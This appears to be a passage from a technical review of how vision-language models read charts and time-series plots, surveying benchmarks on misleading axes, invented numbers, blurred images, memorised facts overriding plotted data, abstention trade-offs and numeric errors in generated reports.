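| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Numbers and plot | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | Numbers | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Numbers | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 with analysis tools | Tools that query the data | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Rankings and comparisons between periods depend on combining intervals, which was the hardest skill for every model in the table except the one with tools. Tools for peak finding and basic statistics helped, but the model that used them, GPT-5.4, also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Wang and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 without tools for that reason.

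All three vision-language models did better at finding an interval than at choosing a time scale, and the study suggests that the plots helped. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern without a plot, and the study didn't test any of the vision-language models without one.

Some models also score higher on multiple choice than when they write their own answers. Across all questions, GPT-4o scored 0.77 on multiple choice and 0.67 on written answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 and 0.60. The written-answer scores are more relevant here because a model writing a report has no options to choose from.

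*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) does require models to work from images. It contains 243 examples from 22 kinds of experiment that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. The plots include oscillations, decays and two-dimensional maps, and 186 of the examples are simulated. Each model received the plot and a written explanation of the experiment, then answered six kinds of question. The table leaves out the questions on scientific significance.

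| Model | Describing the plot | Judging the outcome | Judging a fitted curve | Extracting parameters | Diagnosing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 57.2 | 84.4 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 54.3 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 49.0 | 76.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.1 | 42.8 | 50.6 | 62.5 | 55.6 |

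Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the general-purpose models, at 72.3. A version of Qwen3.5-35B that NVIDIA trained for these plots reached 74.7.

Most models could describe a plot but often drew the wrong conclusion from it, usually one that was too favourable. Across all 18 models, 60.7% of the verdicts on cases with poorly chosen settings were "expected behavior". Some models also called unreliable fitted curves reliable, at rates ranging from 6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 74% for InternVL3-38B. A model making the same errors in a report could describe a failed test as normal or quote the slope of a trend line that doesn't match the points.

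Labelled examples of each outcome helped the strongest models a lot, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagnosis score from 71.2 to 89.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 60.5 to 89.4. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing what a failure looks like, and users can partly fix this by including reference plots. But the same kind of prompt lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 18.4 points, so it doesn't help every model. The description scores also deserve some caution, because the judges were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the models in the test.

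### Correct readings, wrong comparisons

The formula for reversals assumes that a model compares its readings correctly. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, found that models don't always do this. They asked four models 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart, with the answer options in five different orders. The charts came from a standard test of how well people read charts, but used new synthetic data so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers.

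| Model | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 86.4% | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.7% | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 73.2% | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 135 |

The researchers then sorted the 309 wrong answers by cause, using each model's explanation. The categories were misunderstanding the question, misperceiving the chart, reasoning wrongly from what the model had perceived, and incoherence, such as an explanation that contradicts the answer.

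In one case, Claude's readings were good enough to answer the question, but its reasoning failed. Asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea, Claude read South Korea's speed as 14.5 and listed ten countries as slower, including two whose speeds it gave as 16.8. Its own readings supported the correct answer, eight, but it answered 11.

For Claude, misread values caused many of the errors on pie charts and stacked bar charts. On line and area charts, the errors were spread more evenly across reasoning and incoherence. If this holds more widely, better value reading alone won't fix wrong claims about line charts, and having code compare the values would help. The evidence is thin because Duan and colleagues give this breakdown only for Claude, a 2025 model with 67 errors spread over all chart types. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

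### When the axis misleads

A model can see the shape of a plot correctly and still make a false claim, because what the shape means depends on the axes. Four kinds of axis often cause this:

| Axis | Visual impression | Wrong claim | What the data say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted, with 0 at the top | The line goes down | "Demand fell." | Demand rose from 20 to 80 kW |
| Truncated, starting at 60 kW | Building A's bar is ten times as tall as Building B's | "A's peak was ten times B's." | The peaks were 80 and 62 kW |
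| Uneven, with January, February, March, June and December equally far apart | The line gets steeper | "Growth accelerated." | Demand rose by 1 kW every month |
| Double, 0 to 100 kW for A and 0 to 50 kW for B | The lines cross | "Both used the same power." | A used 60 kW and B used 30 kW |

Reading values carefully avoids all four errors. Interpolating between the two nearest ticks gives the right value on an inverted or truncated axis and the right date on an uneven one. On a plot with two vertical axes, the model also has to use the axis for the series it is reading.

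A truncated axis can make rankings more reliable. On an axis from 60 to 80 kW, an error of 2% of the axis range is only 0.4 kW. A model with errors of that size would almost never reverse the order of two values 2 kW apart, although it might exaggerate the difference.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested how much such designs change models' answers. They drew 800 pairs of charts, one normal and one misleading version of the same data, and asked ten models the same question about both. Inverted axes significantly shifted the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing line charts affected nine, truncated axes on bar charts affected seven, and double axes affected five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust and noticed the inversion in 79 of 100 charts. None of the five open models mentioned the inversion. These significance tests don't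 measure how many answers became wrong.

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of nineteen models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4%, barely above the 25.6% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 25.1% on charts with truncated axes, 28.1% with inverted axes and 35.5% with double axes. People averaged 39% and 49% on two parts of the test, and the models did worse on both.

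Newer models do much better. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 70.5% of 305 questions about misleading charts, compared with 55.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The earlier study used different questions, so the numbers don't measure progress exactly. Gemini still chose the answer that the misleading design suggested on 19.3% of all questions, which accounts for about two thirds of its errors.

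### Extracting or redrawing the data

One possible remedy is to have a model turn the chart into a table and answer from the table alone, where an inverted or truncated axis has no effect. Another is to redraw the chart from the table with standard settings. Tonglet and colleagues tried both on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Answering from the table raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points, but extraction errors lowered it by up to 8.5 points on normal charts. Redrawing gave smaller gains, significant for two of the three models, with no significant loss on normal charts.

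Giving the model the table together with the misleading image didn't help significantly, and neither did listing the axis labels or warning it about the specific flaw. The models tended to follow the image when it conflicted with the text. At least for these older models, the misleading image had to be removed.

The same remedies did little for Qwen3-VL-8B in the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. Answering from a table raised its accuracy by 3.6 points, and redrawing lowered it by 1.3, a difference of only four questions. The breakdown of errors suggests why the table helped so little:

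| Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Misled by the design | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 45.6% | 40.0% | 14.4% |
| Table only | 49.2% | 29.5% | 21.3% |
| Redrawn chart | 44.3% | 35.4% | 20.3% |

The table protected the model from many misleading designs, but other errors cancelled most of the gain. Tonglet and colleagues found that inverted and double axes make extraction less accurate.

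Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining the image with extracted text. Their system, ChartCynics, enlarges the title, legend and axes and has a model look for anomalies without seeing the question. Separately, it extracts the text and numbers. It then weighs the two sets of findings against each other and answers. Without extra training, this raised accuracy from 45.6% to 60.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 70.5% to 81.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

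In *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found that extraction helps strong models. They had models extract structured information about the chart before answering, and measured how far the misleading version of a chart moved answers away from the faithful interpretation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 with extraction. In one example, the model had called a moderate increase a moderate decrease because the axis was inverted, and extraction corrected the error.

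### Pictures or digits

A user who has the data could paste the numbers into the prompt instead of a plot. Early results favoured the plot for recognising patterns. Liu, Liu and Prakash (2024), in *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers*, asked GPT-4o to classify time series such as heart recordings and underwater sound. With a few labelled examples, it recognised whale calls 91.0% of the time from pictures and 50.0% from digits, which is no better than guessing. One recording took up to 60,000 tokens as digits and 85 as a picture.

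This comparison overstates the advantage of seeing a plot. In the text version, the digits took so much space that the model could receive only one example for two classes. In the picture version, a planning step supplied hints about what to look for and chose to show the whale calls as spectrograms, so software had already computed the frequencies. Without that step, accuracy on whale calls was close to guessing. With no labelled examples in either version, the gap was 70.0% to 50.0% on whale calls, and there was no gap on muscle recordings.

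Follow-up studies with newer models still find an advantage for plots, but only on some tasks. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) tested models on matching questions with the same series as text, as an image or as both, and most did better with only the image than with only the text. Providing the text along with the image often made models do worse, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the larger InternVL3 models benefited from having both. *KairosVL* (2026) cites several studies in which models that see plots outperform those that read digits, and attributes the difference to the length of the digit strings.

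*TSRouter* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the split between tasks most clearly. Averaged across models, plots gave the best results on three of four pattern-perception subtasks, while text did better on forecasting. Neither was consistently better for reasoning or decisions. The largest vision-language model scored 64.0% on perception and 24.4% on forecasting, while the largest text model scored 48.9% and 31.6%. These are different models, so the input format explains only part of the gaps, and the forecasting gap could be due to chance.

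Yu and colleagues then trained a small system to choose both the model and the input format for each question. Its choices led to correct answers on 51.3% of all questions, compared with 39.1% for always using the largest vision-language model.

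## Numbers invented when the plot does not show them

Some wrong numbers in a report describe things the plot does not show. In the example of the two office buildings, a model reported that Building A's peak was 9% higher than the day before, although the plot covered a single day. Reading the plot more accurately wouldn't have prevented this error. The model needed to detect that the previous day's data was missing and leave the number out.

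A model may invent a number when the question is about something missing from the plot, the prompt contains a false number, or the image is too damaged to read. It may also output a value from its training data instead of reading the plot. In any of these cases, a prompt that requires a number and gives no option to decline can make an invented one more likely.

### Missing information and false premises

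*ChartHal* (Wang, Cui et al., 2025) tested 15 models on 1,062 questions about charts from research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and experts checked them. Of these questions, 239 have an answer in the chart, 269 are unrelated to the chart, 344 ask about something missing from it, and 210 contradict it. Models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was free of hallucination. The table gives the share that passed.

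| Model | Answerable | Unrelated | Missing | Contradicts the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| o4-mini | 67.4% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 mini did best on answerable questions but was among the worst on unanswerable ones, so a good chart-reading score is weak evidence of whether a model will invent an answer. Higher reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5's overall score. A correction method that checks answers with object detectors raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 4% to 11% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 54% to 51%. The scores cover every kind of hallucination, not just invented numbers, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

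*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them newer, on 250 bar, line and pie charts. For each chart, one question asked for data that the chart doesn't contain, one assumed an element that doesn't exist, and one stated a wrong value as fact. The prompt included an instruction to point out anything the figure didn't show. An answer scored 1 for rejecting the premise, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it. For 100 of the figures, models also wrote descriptions after seeing a caption with two or three false claims. The last column is the share of those claims on which the description followed the image rather than the caption.

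| Model | Data not in chart | Nonexistent element | False value | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The wording of a question strongly affects whether a model invents an answer. Gemma 3 almost always recognised when a question plainly asked for missing data, but when a question assumed that a missing element was in the plot, it usually accepted the assumption. In the office-building example, "What was the outdoor temperature at 14:00?" should be fairly safe to ask even if the plot does not show temperature. "How far above the dashed limit line did Building A rise?" is riskier if the plot has no such line.

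A false value in a question can lead a model to calculate another false value. When a question wrongly gives Building A's peak as "about 100 kW" and asks how much higher it was than Building B's, a model that uses that figure answers 38 kW instead of the correct 18 kW. The number 38 appears nowhere in the plot or the data.

These scores may be somewhat generous, because GPT-4o was the judge. When it graded ordinary chart descriptions, it caught hallucinated content in only 2 of the 30 cases where human annotators had found some.

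### Blurred and covered plots

In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) built a test called CHART NOISe from charts with blur, visual noise, compression and covered areas. Each question lists several statements about a chart, and the model has to pick the false one. The table shows how many of 100 questions each of three models from 2024 and 2025 got right when the charts were severely damaged. The numbers in brackets are how many times the model complained about the image or asked for a better one.

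| Damage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 (20) | 51 (9) | 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Impulse noise | 59 (0) | 67 (2) | 67 (2) |
| Pixelation | 55 (0) | 72 (0) | 79 (0) |

Under severe defocus blur, Gemini got 50 questions right and gave a warning 11 times, so at least 39 of its wrong answers came with no warning. Across the three kinds of severe blur, the models gave a warning in 12% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the seven other kinds of severe damage.

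Covering labels and other important areas, up to 7% of the image, reduced each model's correct answers by 10 to 12. Covering random areas usually had a smaller effect. The models often didn't mention that anything was missing. Picking the wrong statement from a list isn't the same as inventing a number, but Shin and colleagues also found invented values in the models' explanations.

The experiment by Oamen and colleagues comes closer to isolating invention. They blurred one piece of text in each of 228 figures, and human reviewers confirmed that the rest of the figure didn't reveal it. Models then had to answer a question about the blurred text, with no hint that anything was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in 8% and gave a specific answer in 96%. These add up to more than 100% because a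 response can describe the text as unreadable and still include a guess.

GPT-5.2 acknowledged the blurred text more often when asked only to describe the figure (23%) than when asked direct questions. Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions make models more likely to give definite answers. The blurred text included names as well as numbers, so these rates don't measure invented numbers alone.

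A model that gives a number for a blurred label may have inferred it from context rather than invented it. If the tick labels on an axis are 0, 20, a blurred label, 60 and 80, the blurred one must be 40. On 215 figures where the context revealed the blurred text, 66% of Gemini's specific answers and 59% of GPT-5.2's were correct. Where the context didn't reveal it, the models' specific answers were correct 5–14% of the time.

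### When a remembered fact overrides the plot

Many plots show subjects covered in a model's training data, such as national GDP or the climate of a large city. A model can then give a value from its training data instead of taking one from the plot. That value is fabricated as a reading of the plot, even if it is correct.

In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used charts that contradict well-known facts to separate what models read from a chart from what they already know. In one example, Mars has a larger bubble than Jupiter, and the question is which planet has the larger diameter. They tested 15 models on 48 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in 120 different orders. The options included the chart's answer, the true answer and "Omit" for models that were unsure.

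Choosing the true answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the chart, because the model may have been unable to read it. The researchers therefore also replaced the real names with neutral placeholders, so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

| Model | Chart's answer, placeholder names | Chart's answer, real names | True answer, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% |
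| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36% | 17% | 58% |

Real names lowered GPT-5.5's score by 26 points and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 35, but Gemini's by only 3. Grok read the charts poorly even with placeholder names, so memory explains only part of its low score. Thirty people who answered the same questions chose the chart's answer 61% of the time and the true answer less often than chance.

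Telling models to treat the chart as correct helped some but not others. Lee and colleagues scored each model from −1 (always follows the remembered fact) to +1 (always follows the chart), adjusting for how well it reads charts and knows the facts. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from −0.50 to +0.60 and Gemma 4 31B's from +0.17 to +0.78. GPT-5.5's score didn't change significantly. On one question about company revenues, GPT-5.5 followed the chart 97% of the time without the instruction and 29% with it.

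The opposite instruction, to put known facts first, moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from +0.89 to −0.84. A report prompt that encourages the use of background knowledge could therefore make an otherwise reliable model favour that knowledge over the chart. Oddly, the same instruction moved Qwen3-VL-32B towards the chart, to +0.26. Its median answer length grew from 7 tokens to 212, and its answers typically began by going through the chart, which may have led it to use the plotted values.

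The study ran models with adjustable reasoning at their lowest setting, so the results may differ for models that reason at length. Memory should also matter much less for private data. No model has learned how much power Building B used last Tuesday, although it may have learned what is typical of office buildings.

### Misread or invented?

When a plot does show the quantity in question, a single wrong answer can't tell us where the number came from.

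A made-up line chart titled "Monthly mean temperature in Oslo, 2025" has an axis from −10 to 30 °C. The July point is at 21 °C, but the model answers 18 °C. It may have read the point 3 °C too low. But 18 °C is also a typical July temperature for Oslo, so the model may have answered without using the point. The model's own explanation isn't reliable enough to show which happened.

Changing the data can. Keep the title, labels, axis and question the same, redraw the line with new values, and ask again:

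| July value on the plot | Reads the point 3 °C too low | Gives a remembered 18 °C | Averages the plot with an expected 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| 9 °C | 6 °C | 18 °C | 12 °C |
| 15 °C | 12 °C | 18 °C | 15 °C |
| 27 °C | 24 °C | 18 °C | 21 °C |

All three explanations predict the same answer for the original plot and different answers for the new ones. With enough versions, one can fit the line

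answer = a + b × plotted value.

A slope b near 1 means the answer follows the data, even if every reading is off by the same amount, while a slope near 0 means it doesn't. Checking only whether the answer changes would miss a model that invents a new number each time, because its answers also change but don't follow the plotted values.

The values for the other months have to change too. Suppose the model reads the August point, which is at 18 °C, instead of the July point. If only July changes, the model still answers 18 °C, and the number looks invented even though it came from the plot. If August changes as well, the answer changes with it.

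A slope of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because either a misread axis scale or a pull towards an expected value can produce it. Replacing "Oslo" with an invented station name helps to distinguish the two. If the slope rises to about 1, the name was causing the pull.

Asking the question without the image is also worthwhile here, as with the spectrograms of spoken words. *DataVista* by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tests models on videos that contain charts. Five models answered 39.4% of the multiple-choice data-reading questions correctly without seeing the video, and 71.4% with frames from it. The researchers had already removed questions that one model could answer from the text alone.

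In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a large changed-data test. They took 440 questions from three existing chart tests, had a model rebuild each chart as plotting code, and drew ten versions of each chart with new data. Fifteen models answered the questions. The table covers only the nine commercial models and, for each model, only the questions it answered correctly on the original chart.

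| Source of the charts | Correct on the new chart | New wrong answer | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| CharXiv | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |

Redrawing the charts did not by itself lower scores. On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three, the commercial models averaged 56.7% on the original charts, 57.1% on redrawn charts with the same data and 44.7% on charts with new data. But new data can make a question harder. In one case, the axis no longer showed the month in the correct answer, so the models had to work it out.

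A model that repeats its old answer after a chart's data changes may not have used the new data, but the repetition doesn't prove this. One chart showed how long a person had spent on different pastimes over the years. When the data changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its old answer, "Watching TV", with an explanation that fitted the original chart better. But the two charts looked much alike, so misreading the new one could have led to the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate memory from misreading or chance. New wrong answers are ambiguous too, because the categories record only whether an answer changed, not whether the change followed the data.

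Edits that shouldn't affect the answer make a good control. In the bar-chart experiments by Niu and colleagues, the names were meaningless words, so the models had no facts to recall. Edits unrelated to the requested bar turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, in fewer than 1% of pairs, so random instability can't explain much of how those models responded to relevant changes.

### What it costs to let a model decline

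The simplest remedy is to let the model answer "cannot be determined". The option may go unused, though, as "null" did on PlotGround-1k.

An explicit instruction works better. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images, none of which were charts. With the image and question unchanged, an instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient or uncertain raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. An unrelated instruction about harmful requests changed it by only −2 to +13 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

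InternVL3-8B refused 27% of the questions without the instruction and 66% with it. It refused more often when the instruction came before the question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when the instruction came after. Training the models to refuse had a larger effect, but some of their responses then combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A report that did the same might say "The label is unreadable, but the peak is about 40 kW," which would still give the reader a number.

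Tests of whether a model declines unanswerable questions should also measure whether it answers the answerable ones. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly identified 96.7% of unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost all answerable ones as unanswerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) treats abstention as a trade-off between answering correctly when the evidence is there and declining when it isn't.

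The chart studies don't report what share of good readings models would lose by abstaining. ChartHal doesn't separate refusals from other errors on its answerable questions, and Lee and colleagues count "Omit" together with wrong answers. The ChartHal results do suggest that the loss isn't fixed, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B did far better than the 7B version on questions about missing information and slightly better on answerable questions too.

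The cost also depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Suppose an instruction raises correct refusals by 40 percentage points and makes the model refuse 2% of the answerable questions:

| Question set | Unanswerable | Answerable | Inventions prevented | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reporting | 50 | 950 | 20 | 19 |
| A set like ChartHal | 823 | 239 | 329 | 5 |

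In routine reporting, the instruction makes the model leave out almost one number that the plot does show for every invented number it prevents. This loss looks negligible on a test made up mostly of unanswerable questions. The instruction may still be worthwhile, because a person can notice a missing number and read it from the plot, but may not notice an invented one.

A fair test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. The "dual accuracy" score in *Dr. No* (2026) gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question and declines its unsolvable twin, so always answering and always refusing both score zero. The unanswerable versions mustn't be recognisable from the image alone. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a test that blanks out table cells to make questions unanswerable, in which a simple classifier could identify the altered images with over 99% accuracy without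 seeing the questions. Blurred chart labels could also reveal which questions are unanswerable. A safer design leaves the plot intact and, if it shows Tuesday but not Monday, asks about the peak on each day.

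## Numerical errors in written reports

When a vision-language model is asked for a report rather than a specific value, such as Building A's peak, it has to choose which numbers to include. It also has to derive numbers that no single mark on the plot shows, such as averages and percentage changes. Because it writes each sentence with the earlier ones in context, an early mistake can affect later sentences.

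The error rate depends partly on which numbers a report includes. A report with only the highest and lowest values may contain no errors, while one that also includes the average, the date of the peak and the change since last week has more numbers that could be wrong. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the report left out.

Derived numbers can be far less accurate than the readings behind them. Suppose Building A peaked at 76 kW on Monday and 80 kW on Tuesday, a rise of 5.3%. If a model reads Monday's peak 2% too high and Tuesday's 2% too low, it reports a rise of 1.1%, even though both readings are within a 2% tolerance. If it reads both peaks 2% too high, the percentage change is correct. Averages are less sensitive to reading errors, because independent errors partly cancel. With a typical error of 2 kW in each of 24 hourly readings, the average is off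 by about 0.4 kW. But a model can write down an average without listing any readings, and then the errors may not cancel.

In one *CaTS-Bench* caption, an early error seems to have led to others. The data are an index of agricultural productivity in Malawi, which started at 85.99 in 2008 and peaked at 110.47 in 2017. LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, gave the right peak value but dated it to 2014. It then described a decline, with values below 100 in 2015 and 2016 and a value of 100.06 in 2017. The index is 100 in 2015 by definition, and there was no lasting decline after 2014. But the described decline is consistent with the wrong peak date, so the caption reads coherently.

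### How errors add up

If each number in a report is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n numbers are right is pⁿ. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on single values in October 2026 was 87.5% at a 5% tolerance and 73.8% at a 2% tolerance. Those rates would give the following results:

| Numbers in the report | All within 5% | All within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 73.8% |
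| 5 | 51% | 22% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 20 | 7% | 0.2% |

If each report contains ten numbers, each number would have to be right about 99% of the time for nine out of ten reports to be free of errors.

Real errors aren't independent, because the numbers in a report often come from the same plot. If every error came from misreading an entire axis, 87.5% of ten-number reports would have no errors and the other 12.5% would be entirely wrong. Plots also differ in difficulty. If a model gets 97.5% of values right on half of the plots and 77.5% on the other half, its average is still 87.5%, but 43% of its ten-number reports are free of errors, compared with 26% if errors were independent. The average report contains 1.25 wrong numbers in all of these cases, but the errors are concentrated in fewer reports when they aren't independent.

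Shared causes therefore tend to make error-free reports more common than the formula predicts. Carried-over errors have the opposite effect, because they make later numbers less accurate than answers to separate questions would be. A report should also contain fewer errors than the table suggests if most of its numbers are printed values, and more if most are percentage changes.

Errors also accumulate when software checks a report. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram et al., 2026) used a coding agent to compare cardiologists' notes with the ECG recordings they described. The agent confirmed 83.0% of the individual findings, but every finding in only 66.9% of the notes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the failures traced 63% of them to the tool that marks the parts of each heartbeat, often because a value fell just on the wrong side of a threshold.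 In other cases, the cardiologist's note was wrong.

### Early studies of captions

The first studies of image descriptions by general-purpose models used close reading rather than error rates. In *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images*, Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch (2023) examined 42 descriptions of 21 images, four of them graphs. OpenAI's GPT-Vision miscounted objects, misinterpreted graphics and relied too much on text in the image. It sometimes sounded sure when it was wrong and unsure when it was right, a particular problem for readers who can't see the image.

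Later tests show that the reliance on text has weakened in the best models but not in all of them. In the 2026 test by Oamen and colleagues, which used false captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 usually followed the image, while Phi-4 Multimodal rarely did. That test covers claims supplied in the prompt. *CaTS-Bench* provides more evidence on numbers that models choose and calculate themselves.

### What CaTS-Bench measures

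*CaTS-Bench* takes its time series from 11 domains: air quality, border crossings, crime, demography, road injuries, COVID-19, carbon emissions, diet, Walmart sales, online retail and agriculture. Its main test set has 1,746 captions, covering every domain except air quality. Four language models drafted the captions, and two of the researchers rewrote and checked them. The series are short, with 27 values on average.

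Models receive a line plot, background such as the place and the unit, and the complete series as text, but not the series' mean, standard deviation, minimum or maximum. A model can find the maximum by looking for the largest number in the text, without using the plot. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model would describe the same series from an image alone.

The first of the two numeric measures, numeric fidelity, compares the caption with the rewritten one. It combines the accuracy A of the numbers that match and the share R of the reference numbers that the caption includes, as a weighted harmonic mean:

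score = 1 / (0.3/A + 0.7/R).

A report with perfect accuracy (A) but 50% coverage (R) scores 0.59, while one with perfect coverage but 50% accuracy scores 0.77. The weights reflect the view that leaving out an important number often does more harm than a small rounding difference. This weighting is reasonable for rounding errors but not for invented numbers. Since A covers only matched numbers, an extra invented number that matches nothing in the reference need not lower the score.

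The second measure checks the statistics stated in a caption against the data. A language model extracts any mean, standard deviation, minimum or maximum, and each counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Omitting a statistic carries no penalty.

A 5% tolerance is very loose for a series that barely changes. In one example, the death rate in Papua New Guinea stays between 6.40 and 6.68 per 1,000 people over five years, so any value in the series would count as a correct mean, minimum and maximum. The example is meant to show a success, because the model gave the mean as 6.49 and the true value is 6.52. But in the same caption, the global death rate falls from 7.57 to 7.16, while in the reference it rises from 7.53 to 8.57. The second measure misses that error because it covers only the main series' statistics.

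### Means, extremes and standard deviations

The table shows the share of stated values that were correct, averaged over domains, and the numeric fidelity score. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are from late 2025, and the other models are older.

| Model | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Numeric fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.820 |
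| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 0.757 |
| QwenVL | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% | 0.544 |
| QwenVL, fine-tuned | 74.4% | 97.7% | 94.2% | 0.669 |
| QwenVL, writing programs | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.637 |
| Idefics 2 | 46.0% | 68.9% | 63.9% | 0.514 |
| Idefics 2, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 0.748 |

The commercial models made almost no errors when finding an extreme value, but calculating a mean was harder. Accuracy on means varied widely by domain. GPT-4o gave a correct mean for all the demographic series but only 53.7% of the COVID-19 series. *CaTS-Bench* concludes that the length of a series doesn't affect accuracy on means, but its own results suggest that it does. Of the eight domains with separate results, the three with the longest series have the three lowest scores for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

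Standard deviations look much worse. Gemini 3 Flash got 71.8% of them right and GPT-5.1 52.3%. Results by domain suggest that part of the problem lies in the scoring:

| Domain | Average length | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | QwenVL, writing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road injuries | 3.6 | 13.2% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Demography | 5.0 | 28.3% | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| Border crossings | 21.5 | 45.5% | 41.5% | 76.8% |
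| COVID-19 | 71.8 | 33.7% | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| Crime | 76.9 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 96.1% |

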